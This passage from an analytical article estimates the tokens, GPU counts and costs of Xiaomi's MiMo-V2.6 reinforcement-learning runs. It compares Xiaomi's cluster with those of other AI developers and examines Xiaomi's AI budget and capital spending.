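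Sources differ on how many tokens each step involved. Luo's post of 17 September gave about 2 billion, while the technical report gives 2.7 to 3.7 billion. The live page supports Luo's figure early in the runs. 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026) recorded 25.1 billion tokens after 12 steps for Pro and 40.5 billion after 17 steps for Flash, or about 2.1 and 2.4 billion per step. The number of rollouts per step was fixed, so the difference must come from their length or from how Xiaomi counted tokens. 爱范儿 also noted that the average rollout length was still rising and had reached nearly 100,000 tokens for Pro and somewhat more for Flash. The technical report's range corresponds to 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per rollout, so it most likely describes the later steps, though Xiaomi has not explained the discrepancy.

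If so, Pro trained on between 74 and 92 billion tokens. That is surprisingly little computation for the $1.14 million spent on training. By the rule used above, 80 billion tokens take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the model's pre-training. An H800 at 40% utilisation would need some 14,000 hours, which works out to about $80 per GPU-hour, while renting such a GPU costs a few dollars an hour. The GPUs must have run far below 40% utilisation, unless the costs include much besides GPUs. Very long texts explain some of the gap, since they need extra computation that the rule ignores and they fill the GPUs' memory. Slower chips such as the H20 would explain some more.

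### How many GPUs the spending implies

Because utilisation is so uncertain, hourly spending is a better guide to the number of GPUs than the arithmetic. 爱范儿 reported about $30,900 an hour for both runs together. The Paper's slightly later figures give a similar total. Pro had cost $890,000 after 43 hours and Flash $397,000 after 38 hours, or about $20,700 and $10,400 an hour. At that rate, Pro would have reached its final cost in a little over five days, consistent with the stated "under six".

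Xiaomi has not published the price per GPU-hour behind these figures. H800s rented for about $2 an hour in 2025, and $3 is a plausible price for a newer chip or a dearer contract:

$31,000 ÷ $2 ≈ 15,500 GPUs

$31,000 ÷ $3 ≈ 10,300 GPUs

The second result is close to the 10,000 GPUs in Jiemian's report, but it depends on the assumed price. At $4 an hour, it would be 7,750.

The technical report mentions "thousands of GPUs in a single run" but gives no exact count. The estimate of 6,900 to 10,350 GPUs for Pro and 3,500 to 5,200 for Flash fits that description reasonably well. 新智元 writes that Xiaomi used 4,000 GPUs but gives no source. If that number covers both runs, each GPU cost almost $8 an hour, and if it refers to Pro alone, a little over $5. Both are high for an H800 or an H20. If it refers to Flash alone, the cost is about $2.60 an hour, which is more plausible. The unsourced figure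 isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to take the low end of the estimates seriously.

TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) also describes the amounts on the live page as "running compute costs", which could include more than GPUs. When a model practises programming, it needs thousands of isolated test environments, which run largely on ordinary processors. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a scheduling system, already used to train MiMo models, that reduces the use of such outside resources by up to 71.2%. Xiaomi probably would not have built it if these resources were cheap. If they made up a fifth of the spending, the estimates would fall to about 12,400 GPUs at $2 and 8,300 at $3.

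The dollar amounts on the live page also do not show who owns the GPUs. They could be rent, paid by the hour or month. An owner has no hourly bill, so the amounts could also be a price it chose for its own accounts, perhaps the market rent or a share of the purchase cost.

They also do not show that the GPUs were in one place. Pro and Flash were separate jobs, which could have run in separate data centres. Within each job, the GPUs that generated rollouts did not have to wait for the training GPUs. They used a slightly outdated version of the model, which Xiaomi replaced from time to time. This puts much less strain on the network than pre-training does. The report's list of breakdowns points to hardware in more than one cluster. Flash stopped once because a cluster for the computer-security tasks failed, and Pro had to restart when it lost its network connection to the grading model. The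 security cluster may have held only test environments, but the training did not depend on one tightly connected block of machines.

The same report refers several times to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, when describing how the GPUs generated rollouts. This is a small clue, but Xiaomi probably used Nvidia GPUs for that work rather than Huawei processors.

According to 新智元, Luo wrote that a team of a few dozen people had staked all its computing power on finding out how far reinforcement learning could go. If this is literally true, the two runs used all the computing power the MiMo team had, and the team had between 4,000 and 15,500 of Xiaomi's GPUs in September 2026. Xiaomi must have had others to serve the V2.5 models to customers. But the runs took place 21 months after Jiemian's report, and Xiaomi could have bought or rented many of these GPUs in the meantime, regardless of what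 happened to the cluster it was reportedly building in 2024.

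## How the cluster compares with others

Ten thousand GPUs can represent very different amounts of computing power, so any comparison with other companies depends on the chip. A common unit is the H100 equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. The H100 and the H800 both perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, while the H20 performs 148 trillion:

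10,000 H800s × (989 ÷ 989) = 10,000 H100 equivalents

10,000 H20s × (148 ÷ 989) ≈ 1,500 H100 equivalents

This unit measures only arithmetic speed. 10,000 H20s equal about 11,900 H100s in memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running a finished model.

The conversion also depends on the number format. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, puts the computing power of Huawei's 950DT at 13% of that of Nvidia's GB300, while 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了* puts it at about 20% on 8-bit numbers. Both are probably right. Huawei rates the 950DT at about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, compared with roughly 5,000 trillion for the GB300. On 4-bit numbers, the figures are about 2,000 trillion and roughly 15,000 trillion, which fits MiniMax's 13%.

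Some published counts cover all the chips a company has bought. The research firm Omdia estimated that Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. Companies of that size spread their chips over many sites and use a large share of them to run finished models, so neither total is the size of a single cluster.

Other GPU counts are for clusters that are not yet fully working. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that his company xAI had begun training at its site in Memphis, Tennessee, which was planned to have 100,000 H100s. The regional power authority approved the site's full 150-megawatt request only in November. Jiemian's insiders likewise described Xiaomi's cluster as in progress, and no one has reported that it was finished.

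### Clusters in late 2024

The H100 equivalents in this table are estimates from peak speeds on 16-bit numbers. "Stated" means that the operator published the count itself.

| Operator | Date | Chip | Count | H100 equivalents | Basis for count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, one training job | February 2024 | A100 generation | 12,288 | 3,900 | Stated |
| DeepSeek, older cluster | August 2024 | A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Stated |
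| China Mobile, Hohhot | 2024 | Mostly Chinese | About 20,000 | 6,800 | Stated |
| DeepSeek, V3 training | December 2024 | H800 | 2,048 | 2,048 | Stated |
| xAI, Memphis | Late 2024 | H100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Stated |
| Xiaomi | December 2024 | Unknown | About 10,000 | 1,500 (H20) to 10,000 (H800) | Reported |

With H800s, Xiaomi's cluster would have had more than twice the peak speed of the GPUs in ByteDance's job, but only a tenth of the computing power of xAI's site. With H20s, it would have been slower than the 2,048 GPUs that trained DeepSeek-V3.

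ByteDance's training run is the best documented of these. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs at 55.2% utilisation, 1.34 times what Megatron-LM, a widely used open-source training program, achieved. Megatron-LM would have needed about 4,000 more GPUs to match it. In a separate production run lasting several weeks, ByteDance's system recovered from failures more than 100 times. Xiaomi had published nothing comparable by late 2024, and a company new to training at this scale would probably have got less out of the same number of chips.

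DeepSeek's older cluster, which its parent company High-Flyer built in 2021, before DeepSeek existed, had roughly 10,000 GPUs split into two zones. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes zones of about 600 eight-GPU servers each, with only a limited number of links between them. The scheduling software allowed at most one job at a time to run across both zones, although the engineers report that such a job still ran efficiently. They chose a cheaper version of the A100 server, which had about 83% of the speed of Nvidia's standard design in their tests. The whole cluster cost about half as much as one built to that design.

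China's state telecom companies built some of the country's largest clusters, mainly to rent out computing power. China Mobile gave its Hohhot centre's speed as 6.7 exaFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, or about a third of an H100's speed per card. Chinese engineers' 18,432-card system, mentioned earlier, was similar in size. Xiaomi's reported cluster would have had fewer cards than either, but with H800s it would have been faster than Hohhot's.

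### Whether 10,000 GPUs was a basic requirement

Wu calls clusters of at least 10,000 GPUs "a fundamental requirement" for developing cutting-edge language models in China. But the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for the final training run of its V3 model, which took about 2.8 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek released V3, then among the strongest open-weight models in the world, on 26 December 2024, the same day as Jiemian's report.

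Huawei provided another counterexample a few months later. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a 135-billion-parameter model that Huawei trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of its own Ascend processors. The model uses all its parameters for every token, so pre-training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is around 40% more than the estimate for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, although Huawei used fewer than 10,000 chips and each was much slower than an H800.

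But Wu's sentence may refer to everything a developer needs, including chips for experiments and for serving users. An and colleagues at DeepSeek took a similar view of research needs, writing in August 2024 that researchers often train several models at once and that a cluster should therefore have "at least tens of thousands of GPUs". Wu's threshold is a reasonable description of what large Chinese developers owned or wanted at the time, but it is a poor measure of capability because it treats an H20 and an H800 as equal.

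### Clusters in late 2026

By late 2026, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators was still large enough for a Chinese developer to advertise. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0*, published on 4 December 2026, describes reinforcement learning at "10,000-accelerator cluster scale" for M4, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. M4 has 66 billion active parameters, about one and a half times as many as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

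MiniMax used several types of chip for M4, including Huawei's 950DT and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890, and has not said how many of each. If all 10,000 chips were 950DTs, they would equal about 5,000 H100s for 8-bit computation. The chips may also have been in different places. MiniMax trained separate specialist models in 28 domains before merging them, and 雷峰网 writes that the specialists could train in parallel on different clusters.

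Xiaomi's V2.6 runs, which used an estimated 4,000 to 15,500 GPUs, were therefore broadly similar in size. Xiaomi and MiniMax also seem to have divided their computing power similarly between pre-training and reinforcement learning. MiniMax used 20% as much compute for reinforcement learning on M4 as for pre-training. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for V2.6-Pro, or about 24% of what pre-training would have cost (about $10.7 million, at $2 per H800-hour and 40% utilisation).

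Recent figures for the largest Chinese companies are patchy, and they do not all describe clusters:

| Operator | Date | Chip | Count | H100 equivalents | Basis for count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Xining | September 2025 | Its own T-Head chips | 16,384 | 2,000 | Reported |
| Amazon, for Anthropic | October 2025 | Trainium2 | Nearly 500,000 | 330,000 | Stated |
| ByteDance and Tencent, imports | August 2026 | H200 | 10,000 each | 10,000 each | Reported |
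| MiniMax | December 2026 | Mixed | About 10,000 | Unknown | Stated |

The Alibaba figure comes from the state broadcaster CCTV, which showed a China Unicom data centre where Alibaba's chips had a total speed of 1,945 petaFLOPS. If that refers to 16-bit numbers, 16,384 of the chips are only a little faster than 10,000 H20s. The H200s that ByteDance and Tencent each received would be five times as fast, but the reports do not show whether either put them all in one cluster.

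*MegaScale-Omni* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on ByteScale, a ByteDance training system that ran on more than 12,000 GPUs, so ByteDance has had at least that many available for training. In April 2025, Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips. Huawei planned to start selling the Atlas 950 SuperPoD in the last quarter of 2026. It links 8,192 of Huawei's 950DT chips into a single system, so a customer could buy most of a 10,000-card cluster as one product.

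The American sites are far more powerful. By October 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 chips, spread over several data centres, had more than 30 times the computing power of 10,000 H800s.

### Xiaomi's AI budget

Xiaomi has been more open about its AI budget than about its GPUs. In March 2026 Lei Jun wrote that its "R&D and capital investment" in AI would exceed 16 billion yuan that year, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI才女”罗福莉直播展示“钞能力*. At a product launch the same month, he promised at least 60 billion yuan over three years, or $8.7 billion at the exchange rate in Zhang's (2026) *Xiaomi to Invest Over USD8.7 Billion in AI During Next Three Years*. According to the news site 环球网, the pledge includes large models, robots and other physical AI systems, and AI applications, so only part of the money is for the MiMo models.

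The 16 billion yuan covers both research costs and equipment purchases, but the company's later results can be used to estimate the split roughly. 杨京丽 (2026), in *小米Q3财报出炉*, reports that Xiaomi spent 27.4 billion yuan on R&D in the first nine months of 2026, with more than 30% going to AI. That is at least 8.2 billion yuan, or about 11 billion over a full year at the same rate. This would leave about 5 billion of Lei's figure for capital investment, if he and the company use the same definition of AI spending.

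Research spending includes salaries and can include rented computing. Xiaomi spent 33.1 billion yuan on R&D in 2025, or about 1.3 million yuan for each of the 25,457 R&D staff it had at the end of that year. At that average, the 3,000 or so AI staff it had in late 2024 would account for about 4 billion of the 11 billion yuan. The rest could include rented GPUs, depreciation of purchased ones, and AI work by engineers in the phone and car divisions. Xiaomi's R&D workforce shrank by 1,686 people in the year to September 2026, while R&D spending in the first nine months rose by 16.5%. Computing, higher pay, and the development of Xiaomi's own chips may each explain part of the increase.

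Hardware purchases are just as hard to isolate, because Xiaomi reports AI in the same business segment as electric cars. That segment accounted for 2.3 billion of the 3.6 billion yuan in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to 杨's article on the November results. Spending at that rate would cover an AI hardware budget of 5 billion yuan a year, but it could also include a good deal of car-factory equipment. The segment's non-car revenue, which includes sales of AI models, was only 1.2 billion yuan that quarter, according to *最难季度之后，小米要换打法了* (2026). Xiaomi is therefore paying for its AI work mostly out of its other businesses.

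### What a cluster would cost

Renting 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour for a year would cost about $175 million, or 1.2 billion yuan. An and colleagues estimate that about two years of cloud rental can cost as much as buying a cluster, which suggests a purchase price of around 2.4 billion yuan. The 2026 budget could cover either. It could also cover running the hardware for the two V2.6 runs all year, which would cost about 1.8 billion yuan at the reported rate of more than 200,000 yuan an hour.

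The purchase would have been harder to fund in 2024. Xiaomi increased its capital spending that year from 7.7 billion to 10.5 billion yuan, and the segment that includes electric cars accounted for 1.7 billion of the 2.8 billion increase. Buying a 2.4-billion-yuan cluster outright in 2024 would have equalled most of that increase, while Xiaomi was also expanding car production. Ten thousand H20s at their reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 each would have cost about 1 billion yuan before servers and networking. The accounts are more consistent with H20s, rented GPUs or a purchase spread over several years than with a full cluster of faster chips paid for in 2024.

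Xiaomi's largest Chinese rivals spend far more. Tencent's capital spending was about 77 billion yuan in 2024, and in February 2025 Alibaba pledged at least 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan for 2026, including about 85 billion for AI processors. Xiaomi appears to have 5 billion yuan for AI hardware in the whole year, which ByteDance would spend on processors in about three weeks under that plan.
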